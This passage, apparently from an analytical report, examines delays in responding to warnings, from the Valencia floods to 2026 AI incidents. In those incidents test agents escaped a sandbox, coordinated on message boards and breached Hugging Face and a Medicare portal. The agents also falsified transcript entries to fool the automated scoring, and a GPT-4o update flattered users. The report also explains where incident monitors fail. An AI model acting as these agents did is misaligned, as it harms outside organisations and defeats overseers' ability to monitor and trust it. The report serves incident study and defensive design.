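The people who accepted the test had seen the abnormal reading and were responsible for interpreting it, so this looks like estimate lag rather than information lag. It would be action lag if they had privately suspected a leak but carried on, perhaps because of the cost of delay. But less than a week after the explosion, one of BP's two managers on the rig still told senior engineers that he believed in the bladder effect, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. That suggests he was sincere, although someone facing blame also has a reason to defend his decision. Bartlit's team called the explanations that BP's managers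 accepted "facially implausible". An outsider who knew only the two readings might have reached that conclusion before the explosion.

### Valencia, October 2024

Floods in the Spanish region of Valencia killed more than 220 people on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent a warning to people's phones that evening, more than 12 hours after the weather agency's first red warning of the day. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the response, has published a series of rulings on what officials knew. The times below come mainly from Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. (A *dana* is a type of storm common in Spain in autumn.)

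| Time | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7:36 a.m. | Weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level | Officials and the public |
| 5:00 p.m. | Emergency committee meets, and an official suggests a lockdown because of flooding inland | The committee |
| 5:00–6:00 p.m. | Emergency line receives 2,438 calls | Call handlers |
| 5:45 p.m. | Decision to send a phone alert, but no agreed text | The committee |
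| From 6:00 p.m. | Poio ravine and the channels feeding it overflow | Technicians in the next room |
| After 7:00 p.m. | Pictures and calls from mayors reveal the flooding around the ravine | The committee |
| 8:11 p.m. | Phone alert goes out | The public |

The hour after 6:00 is a clear example of information lag. The committee was worried that the Forata dam might fail, and the overworked technicians didn't tell their superiors next door about the ravine.

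The 2 hours and 26 minutes between the decision and the alert were mostly action lag. Officials debated the alert's wording, then had to widen the area it covered when they learned about the ravine. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge, could not reach the region's president, Carlos Mazón, between 6:30 and 7:43, according to call records described in Ara's *The DANA judge*. At 7:54 she received a message telling her to stay calm and not to confine anyone, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house of parliament. A second message, a minute later, called confining a whole province an outrage.

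Estimate lag is harder to establish. Ara's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government knew perfectly well* reports that the judge concluded from recordings of emergency calls that the government knew by 5:10 p.m. how serious the situation was. That may be a reasonable view of what a government has a duty to know, but the committee did not necessarily know what call handlers knew, and calls from towns along one river may reveal little about a ravine elsewhere. Pradas's defense argued that the government had lacked the information to warn people. The judge rejected this, pointing out that officials could have contacted the towns and analyzed the calls.

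Most victims disappeared between 7:00 and 8:00 p.m., according to Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain floods most victims died before civil protection alert*, so the alert came too late for them. But sending the same alert earlier might have helped less than these times suggest, because it advised people to avoid travel, and many of the victims died on the ground floor of their home or on their way down to the garage.

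In her later rulings, the judge gave the content of the warning almost as much attention as its timing. In October 2026 she found that a message telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia, if officials had sent it before 8:57 p.m., according to elDiario.es' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). In November she described confinement as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages, Marco reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (2026). The lockdown proposed at 5:00 p.m. could therefore have put some people in more danger unless officials had also told them to go upstairs.

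These are an investigating judge's conclusions about Pradas and her deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, not trial verdicts. The judge also recommended trying Mazón, but another court refused in March 2026 because it saw no evidence that he had broken the law (The Local, *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods*, 2026). The investigation continued into November, when the judge was examining a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of the danger at the Forata dam (Marco, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, 2026).

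*Confinado el sur de Valencia y el norte de Alicante* (Carro Javaloye, 2026) reports that the regional government confined residents of southern Valencia province and northern Alicante when another storm arrived in October 2026. The government may now act on weaker warnings than it did in 2024, though the storms differed and one decision can't prove it. If so, the region will probably have more false alarms.

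### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm wastes time and money, and it may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. If the effect is large, an agency that acts early on weak signs will have less influence when the signs are strong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings become less effective at prompting action over time for hazards with many false alarms.

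Tornadoes provide the best test because the United States issues so many warnings for them. About 75% are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), in which Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether people took protective action. The false alarm rates people perceived also didn't correlate with the real rates in their counties. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

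Data on deaths and injuries suggest a different answer. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. The study adjusted for other known differences, but places with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to forecast or to see coming, which could cause more deaths even if everyone obeyed every warning.

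False alarms may affect behavior by reducing trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called earlier research inconclusive and matched survey answers with the weather service's records. People's views of the service's accuracy partly reflected its record where they lived. Those who thought it more accurate trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to say they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes also damage trust, so an agency can't protect it just by issuing fewer warnings.

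In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, covered by Insurance Journal, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped.

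Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents in 1996, after evacuation orders for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The false alarm for Bertha had little influence on whether people left for Fran. Two storms in one summer can't show how people would respond after many false alarms, but they suggest that people can forgive an evacuation that proves unnecessary.

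Even where compliance falls, people may be responding sensibly, as nurses may be when most alarms need no action. The public hears tornado warnings far less often than nurses hear alarms, which may be why alarm fatigue is easier to find in hospitals. An engineer who gets two alerts a month is probably more like the residents of South Carolina, while one who gets two hundred a night is more like the nurses.

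## Reports on AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

An AI agent in a hacking test has to behave like an intruder, so the staff monitoring it get many false alarms, much as nurses do on a noisy ward. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests at OpenAI escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published unusually detailed accounts of what its staff noticed and decided in the weeks before the breach.

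### Eight weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to find and use security flaws in practice targets. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but all could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note on this server asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board.

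The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, except for the last column, which is inferred from what people knew at each point.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Most likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet when barred from it | No response described | Information |
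| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and found the message board | Advised that the test need not stop | Estimate |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the package server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing | Information and estimate |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the breach of Hugging Face, which was under way | Nothing | Information |
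| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the test runs at 17:37 | Estimate or action |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test | Little |

OpenAI doesn't say how worried the internal team was in May or whom it told. If the team passed on what it saw and nobody followed up, the lag was in information. If the team thought the behavior was a harmless quirk and kept it to itself, a low risk estimate caused the information lag. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff didn't notice the agents' behavior for weeks, which would be a reason to improve monitoring. But OpenAI reported on 26 August that one team did notice, so better monitoring alone might not have been enough.

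On 27 June, a security tool detected something probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The responders had seen the main warning signs, so a delay in getting information is unlikely to explain why they advised letting the test run.

Learning that the alert came from a hacking test may have reassured the people handling it, because probing a network is normal in such a test. It is much less normal for isolated agents to set up a message board. Suppose one hacking test in a hundred gets seriously out of control. If probing occurs in 90% of those tests and 60% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the estimated risk only from 1% to about 1.5%. If agents set up a message board in 50% of the out-of-control tests and 1% of the harmless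 ones, the ratio is 50, and the two signs together raise the risk to 43%.

The staff may have given the board a much lower ratio because such boards were familiar. OpenAI researchers later told outside investigators that these models had tended to create them since at least May. If boards appear in a quarter of harmless tests, the ratio is only 2 and the risk is 2.9%. That estimate would have been reasonable if someone had checked that the earlier boards did no harm. But agents had used the first one to share information that helped them reach the internet in May. That was a near miss, so the boards' familiarity was not evidence that they were safe.

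OpenAI's wording, that stopping the test "was not required", is also consistent with action lag. The on-call staff may have been worried but had no rule requiring them to stop a test, or they may have doubted their authority to stop one.

The package server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. But the on-call staff had found it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

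Their decision to resume testing looks more reasonable without that information. A compromised server might mean that one piece of software had a flaw, or it might mean that the agents would look for a new way out whenever someone closed the old one. OpenAI's repairs mostly addressed the first possibility. If the two explanations are equally likely, and the chance of another escape within a week is 2% under the first and 60% under the second, the overall chance is 31%, even if the repair is perfect. Someone who knew that agents had been finding ways out since May would have favored the second explanation and put the risk higher.

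### The breach and its discovery

Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had trained some of them while the first message board was running, and the agents soon built another. Early on Saturday 11 July, they obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face. Later they went from running commands on one of its machines to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Someone who reassessed the risk once a day would have had about three chances to do so between the escape and the breach, and almost none once the breach had begun.

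Nobody at OpenAI was reassessing the risk, because no alert had reached them. The company already had software that looks for misconduct in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

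That is plausible, since many agents described openly what they were doing. But OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, catching this incident is easier for it than catching the next one. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless tests the system would have flagged. And the person paged might have reacted as the on-call staff did on 27 June, unless a rule required them to stop the test. OpenAI's new rules require this for the most severe alerts that staff can't quickly dismiss.

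Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it detected the breach from how several signals fit together. This method resembles the hospital score that adds up small abnormalities. Hugging Face seems to have had some action lag too, because it later changed its alerts so that a severe one would page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

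Its disclosure on 16 July described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test environments, apparently with software built for security research. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. In hindsight, the description fits the test that OpenAI had just repaired and restarted. At the time, the people who read the disclosure may not have known about the compromised server, and other organizations also run agents this way.

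The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs more than five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets. The responders probably spent part of that time finding out what had set off the alert. The next day, they found the Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to replace them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials.

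According to CTech, Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and made it public. OpenAI says the Reuters account contains inaccuracies but hasn't specified them. In OpenAI's own chronology, the company also learned of the intrusion after the public disclosure.

By 20 July, OpenAI had little doubt about the danger, and it blocked the test that day. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models mainly responsible was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. These later delays are weak evidence of how anyone estimated the risk, because an organization may need days to stop everything even after it has decided to do so.

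### What outside investigators could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted to fool the automated scoring, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

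A person who read the board would have seen many warning signs. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages in total. The agents also recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Because the agents were reading and answering one another, their 70,000 messages were not independent signs. The first thousand, sent days before the attack began, would have given a reader most of the reason for stopping the test.

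The investigators also found evidence that agents had falsified at least one entry in about 7% of the transcripts, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. The cases were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the monitors use different records from the transcripts OpenAI gave them. If agents can falsify the records a monitor reads, a log that shows no problems is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

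The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

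Wijk and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

None of this does much to explain why people at OpenAI responded as they did. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore could not say whether the on-call staff had good reasons on 27 June, or what the leaders knew when they restarted the tests. The only public account of those decisions is OpenAI's.

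### A fast response and three other cases

Other incidents had very different delays. The table separates the time before anyone noticed a problem from the time it took to act afterward.

| Incident | Before staff noticed | From noticing to action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's message boards, 2026 | 2 weeks | Nearly 8 weeks until responders stopped the tests, apart from a short halt in July |
| British government hacking test, 2026 | Up to 3 days | Less than an hour until staff stopped all runs |
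| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days until OpenAI told the agency |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers were uneasy before its release | 3 days from release until OpenAI began to withdraw it |

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, responded quickly. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines.

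AISI's staff had an easier judgment to make than OpenAI's had on 27 June. Once they had seen malicious code in a real project, almost no harmless explanation remained, whereas OpenAI's staff had traced activity inside the company's own network to a test that was supposed to involve hacking. AISI also had a recent example, since OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a week earlier. That disclosure should have raised anyone's starting estimate of the risk, though AISI doesn't say whether it affected the response.

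Even in this case, agents had been acting against real people and organizations since 25 July without anyone noticing. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. This kind of estimate lag is slower than any that occurs during an incident, and it resembles the system neglect found in the experiments with changing bins.

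**Medicare.** On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The times below come from documents released to parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after a review of old test and training runs.
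- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

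The first 54 days were information lag, since nobody seems to have known about the breach. The next 29 days are harder to classify because OpenAI had the facts. It may have thought the breach was minor or been checking the details. Its review found no evidence that the agent had read personal information, and the prime minister later said none was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). A low estimate of the harm could therefore have been correct, but the agency still needed to know that its portal was open to intruders.

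The way OpenAI sent the message probably added to the delay. The email explained what the model had done, but it described this as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that routinely receives such reports. Staff had to confirm the flaw was real before they could tell how unusual the case was. Calling the agency's head of security might have saved several days.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The company acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. According to CTech, it later explained that monitoring was in place but lacked the settings to catch this kind of event because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. This looks like information lag. In the fourth case, the model found a password, gained administrator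 access and, with nobody intervening, kept collecting credentials until it had used up its computing allowance, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

In these cases, the models also had to judge whether something was wrong. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 alignment assessment that the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Underreaction in an AI agent would look like this. But the instructions gave the models a strong reason to believe they were in a simulation, and Anthropic's conclusion that their reasoning was biased doesn't measure how far their estimates were from a benchmark.

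**GPT-4o.** In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In a review published in May, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It went ahead with the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

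This is probably the clearest case of a faulty estimate among the four, because the people who decided on the release knew about both the testers' unease and the good results from the trial with users. Their mistake may have been to treat the users' approval as reassurance. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in such a trial.

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flattery problem, and testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about such an update as about a sound one. Their unease raises the estimated risk from 5% to 13.6%. If users are 1.5 times as likely to approve of a flattering model, their approval raises the estimate to 19%. Someone who instead thinks approval is four times as likely with a sound model will lower the estimate to 3.8% and release the update. More results of the same kind would make that person more confident that the update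 is sound, when the estimated risk should be rising.

The testers' unease was also hard to weigh against the other evidence because it was vague. OpenAI would have needed to know how often its testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. If that had happened often, the company had some reason to discount their unease.

### What the reports leave out

None of these accounts includes a probability estimate written down during the incident, so every judgment above about estimate lag is an inference from what people did.

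The accounts also include no alerts that proved harmless. Hugging Face mentions the "daily noise" in its security data but gives no figures. AISI comes closest to a useful count, reporting that agents went beyond the limits of the test in only 10 of 122 runs. But it counts runs rather than alerts, and it doesn't say how many of the other 112 runs worried anyone.

Without those numbers, we can't judge how bad the decision of 27 June was. If OpenAI's staff had seen a thousand similar alerts from hacking tests and only this one led to a breach, stopping every time would have interrupted 999 harmless tests. If they had seen five, stopping would have been the obvious choice. The evidence of a message board makes the lower figure more plausible, but the researchers' remark that such boards had been appearing since May suggests a higher one.

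Searching old records only for misbehavior does not solve this problem. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, and by 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company classed two of the latest cases as critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. The review can reveal incidents that staff missed, but not the suspicious episodes that staff investigated and correctly dismissed. Like the studies of collapsed lakes and crashed markets, the published cases were chosen because something had gone wrong.

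A company that reports on itself also decides which of its mistakes to emphasize. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The main text of the technical report mentions the alert of 27 June, but the timeline at the end of the report and the summary do not. The summary says that an internal team saw the message board in May, but omits that on-call staff found it again in June and let the test continue.

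The stronger wording may not be more accurate. OpenAI wrote both documents knowing about the breach, so hindsight bias may have affected them. A company under public pressure may also find it easier to admit missing a signal than to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Outsiders have found incidents that companies had not announced. On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer. By 9 September, independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had traced agents that seemed to be OpenAI's to more websites (Fortune, 2026). The published count of incidents is therefore probably below the true number, and it may rise because more people are looking,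 even if agents behave no worse.

Some commentators suspect the opposite bias. According to Out-Law, they questioned whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That doesn't fit the Medicare case well, since OpenAI sent its first notice to a public inbox three months after the breach. It is harder to rule out that a wish to show off influences how companies describe their agents' abilities. Wijk and colleagues also worried that the AI system they used for analysis might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

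## Escalation triggers for AI incident monitoring

When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, they had to decide how dangerous it was and whether that was dangerous enough to stop a test. An escalation trigger settles the second question in advance, and some triggers also help answer the first. A trigger can depend on a probability, a running total of warning signs or elapsed time, and each type shortens a different delay.

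### Comparing a pause with the loss it averts

The simplest trigger compares two costs. Pause if:

probability that the incident is serious > cost of pausing ÷ loss that the pause averts

Suppose pausing an agent costs $20,000 in lost work and prevents a $1 million loss if the incident is serious. The threshold for pausing is then a 2% chance that the incident is serious, because pausing breaks even at that rate. Over 100 such episodes, pausing every time would cost $2 million, and if two of them were serious, it would also prevent $2 million in losses.

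This rule mainly shortens action lag, because nobody has to feel sure before acting. It also reduces the delay that estimate lag causes. In the first example, the benchmark reaches 3.9% after one alert, so an engineer with a sound estimate would pause at once. The engineer who treats a ratio of 4 as 2 estimates just under 2% at that point and pauses after the second alert, one alert late. With a threshold of 50%, the same engineer would pause three alerts late.

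The rule still depends on someone's estimate. A commander who thinks a building cannot fail will never reach even a low threshold. The loss is also easy to underestimate, because it should include harm to outsiders. If the company would bear only $100,000 of the $1 million, its private threshold is 20%, and someone who estimated the risk well but used that threshold would wait for the third alert. Most of the harm from OpenAI's test in July fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether the test ran.

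The formula also compares pausing now only with never pausing. If a colleague can find out in five minutes whether the server belongs to a supplier, waiting for the answer may be better than either, provided the agent can't do much in that time.

### Adding up the signs

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a running score that needs no probability estimate during the incident. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. In a simple version for AI agents, a monitor checks for a warning sign at regular intervals. Each interval with a sign adds 2 points and each interval without one subtracts 2, but the score never falls below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a set level, such as 6.

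The points come from likelihood ratios, and each point represents a doubling of the odds that the incident is serious. If a sign appears in 80% of intervals when the incident is serious and 20% when it is harmless, its ratio is 4, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 4. An interval without the sign divides them by 4. A score of 6 points means that the evidence since the score was last zero has multiplied the odds by 64.

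The score reduces estimate lag by doing the multiplication that people do badly. Its floor at zero also keeps old reassuring evidence from outweighing new warnings. In the earlier record of ten quiet checks followed by four alerts, the score would trigger an alarm at the third alert, while the fixed-state benchmark ended at 1 in 400,000.

How long an alarm takes can be worked out exactly. Take an alarm level of 4 points in a serious case, and let A be the average number of intervals until the alarm from a score of zero and B the average from a score of 2:

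A = 1 + 0.8 × B + 0.2 × A

B = 1 + 0.2 × A

The second line is shorter because a sign at 2 points sets off the alarm and ends the wait. Solving for A gives about 2.8 intervals. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives a wait of 30 intervals for a false alarm in a harmless case. The first two columns of results below use the same method for higher levels.

| Alarm level | Wait in a serious case | Wait for a false alarm, independent signs | Wait for a false alarm, signs in runs |
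| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 2.8 intervals | 30 | 26 |
| 6 points | 4.5 | 135 | 34 |
| 8 points | 6.1 | 560 | 43 |
| 12 points | 9.4 | 9,090 | 69 |

When warning signs are independent, a higher alarm threshold is worth the added delay. Raising it from 4 points to 6 delays a true alarm by less than two intervals and cuts false alarms by more than three quarters.

The last column shows what happens when signs share a cause. For example, a misconfigured permission may produce an alert in every interval until someone fixes it. In this column, signs still appear in 20% of harmless intervals, but the chance of a sign is assumed to be 80% after an interval with a sign and only 5% after a quiet one. False alarms at 6 points are then about four times as common as they would be if signs were independent. Raising the level to 12 hardly helps, because a single long run of alerts can push the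 score past any reasonable level.

Counting all alerts from one cause as one sign would solve this, but finding out that they share a cause may take some investigation. A team could instead limit the points any one detector can add, but serious incidents also tend to set off the same detector repeatedly, so a limit would delay some true alarms.

A second weakness is that the score drops back between widely spaced signs. An agent that trips a detector in every third interval scores 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and never sets off the alarm. This matters more for AI agents than for factory machines, because an agent may notice the monitoring and slow down.

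### Pausing unless the alert proves false

Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so up to an hour could pass between detection and pause.

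Under a default pause, a test stops unless someone makes the case for continuing it, so hesitation no longer delays stopping. Normally, the test would continue until someone made the case for ending it.

Suppose 5% of the gravest alerts are real, and responders pause by default for any alert they can't clear within half an hour. In that time, they can clear 90% of the harmless alerts, but they also wrongly clear 10% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 alerts, they pause for 45 real incidents and 95 harmless alerts, and miss 5 real incidents. If they instead had to confirm an incident before pausing, and could confirm only 40% of the real ones in that time, they would catch 20 and miss 30. Pausing by default therefore catches 25 more incidents but requires 120 more pauses, which is worthwhile if averting one incident justifies about five extra pauses.

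The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June, the responders traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. If identifying the source is enough to clear an alert, the rule would have changed nothing that day. If responders also had to show that the agents were staying within the limits of the test, it would have required a pause. A deadline alone does not prevent people from accepting a bad explanation. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon accepted one for their pressure reading within the evening.

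The rule also applies only to alerts that a person or software has already graded as most severe, so its time limit does not start for an alert graded one level too low.

### Written estimates, a fresh look and the power to stop

Three cheaper measures can support any of these triggers.

When people write down their probability estimates, a rise in the log from 1% to 4% to 15% may justify calling someone senior. But people may adjust their numbers to get the result they want, as some CIA analysts did. For example, someone who knows that an estimate of 2% would require them to stop a colleague's test has a reason to write 1.5%.

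Asking an outsider to estimate the risk before hearing the team's explanation or current percentage helps keep the leading explanation from biasing the estimate. But an outsider may not know which alerts are routine, and briefing them takes time. This method suits slow incidents, like the one that built up at OpenAI between May and July, better than an attack already under way.

Giving a named person the power to stop an activity directly addresses action lag. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. But that person can be asleep or out of reach. During the floods in Valencia, the president of the regional government was out of reach for more than an hour. The power therefore needs to pass automatically to someone on duty when the named person can't be reached.

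Different people should also make the decisions to pause and to restart. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), new US guidance recommends that executives, once informed of the risks, be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for a restart, when there is usually time to brief them. For a pause, waiting to brief an executive could add the delay that a trigger is meant to remove. A company could let anyone on call pause a test but require an executive's approval to resume it.

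### The Hugging Face signs under three rules

The record of the OpenAI incident gives dates for the warning signs, so we can test different triggers against them. As before, each point below doubles the odds that the test is seriously out of control. The points are illustrative because nobody has measured the true ratios.

| Date in 2026 | Signs that people at OpenAI had seen | Illustrative points |
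| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Message board in use, and internet access despite a ban | 4 |
| 27 June | Network probing, traced to agents using a message board | 3 |
| 5 July | An intruder with administrator control of the package server | 6 |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | 4 |

The single-alert rule stops the test when the warning signs from one date alone total 6 points. The accumulating score stops it when the running total reaches 6. The default pause stops it half an hour after a severe alert unless responders show that the agents stayed within their limits.

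| Rule | First stop |
| --- | --- |
| Single alert | 5 July |
| Accumulating score, minus 1 point for each quiet week | 5 July |
| Accumulating score, no deduction | 27 June |
| Default pause | 27 June, if staff grade the alert as severe |

The two versions of the score differ because more than four weeks passed between the first two dates. By 27 June, the deduction has removed the 4 points from May, so the total is 3 rather than the 7 it would be without the deduction.

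The deduction seems unjustified here because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on these tests, and the agents were busy throughout June. A score should lose points only for intervals when monitoring was working and covered the relevant activity.

A score can correct information lag only if every team adds its warning signs to the same record. The score reaches 6 on 27 June only if that record includes both the May signs, which came from a training run, and the June signs, which came from a hacking test. Scoring each run separately would not have connected them. If the team that saw the first board had told nobody, the total on 27 June would have been 3 under either version.

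According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator control of the package server on the evening of 26 June and created two administrator accounts. Responders found an unauthorized account there on 5 July. If they had paused the test and searched the server on 27 June, they might have found the intrusion eight days earlier, and two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

By 5 July all the rules would have triggered a stop, and OpenAI halted its tests, but it resumed them two days later on a rebuilt server. The outcome depended less on when the trigger fired than on the conditions for restarting. If the rebuild resets the score to zero, the tests resume under any of these rules and the breach follows. The tests remain halted if the score stays at 6 or more until someone explains how the agents kept getting out.

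Suppose the company does reset the score. The alert on 19 July is worth 4 points, so neither the single-alert rule nor the score stops anything that day. The default pause would have been due at 12:33 UTC, half an hour after the alert. Agents were reading the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. This is the best case for the default pause, but OpenAI connected the alert to the hacking test only later. At 12:33, responders may not have known which activity to pause and might have had to stop everything that used the affected accounts.

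The replay has an obvious weakness because anyone who chooses points after a disaster can choose ones that would have prevented it. If all the points are halved, the first stop triggered by the score without deductions moves from 27 June to 5 July, and the single-alert rule never fires. The replay also doesn't show how many harmless tests the same rules would have stopped. OpenAI could find out by applying the rules to its records of tests that ended well.

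### Too many alarms

A company may run thousands of agents at once, and each one can set off false alarms. With 1,000 agents checked hourly and independent warning signs, an alarm level of 6 points produces about seven false alarms an hour. At that rate, engineers would probably develop alarm fatigue, as nurses do.

Raising the threshold to 12 points would cut this to about one false alarm every nine hours, but a true alarm would take roughly nine hours instead of four and a half. If the signs come in runs, however, as in the last column of the earlier table, a threshold of 12 still produces more than 14 false alarms an hour. Grouping alerts by cause would therefore reduce false alarms more than raising the threshold. Teams can also give the alarm a milder consequence, since a false alarm is far less disruptive if it makes a second person look at a log for five minutes than if it stops a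 week of training.

### Triggers that people ignore or move

Aviation has some of the clearest figures on ignored triggers. An approach to landing is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or above the correct flight path when it descends past a set height. Airlines generally require the crew to abandon such an approach, climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation safety, reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

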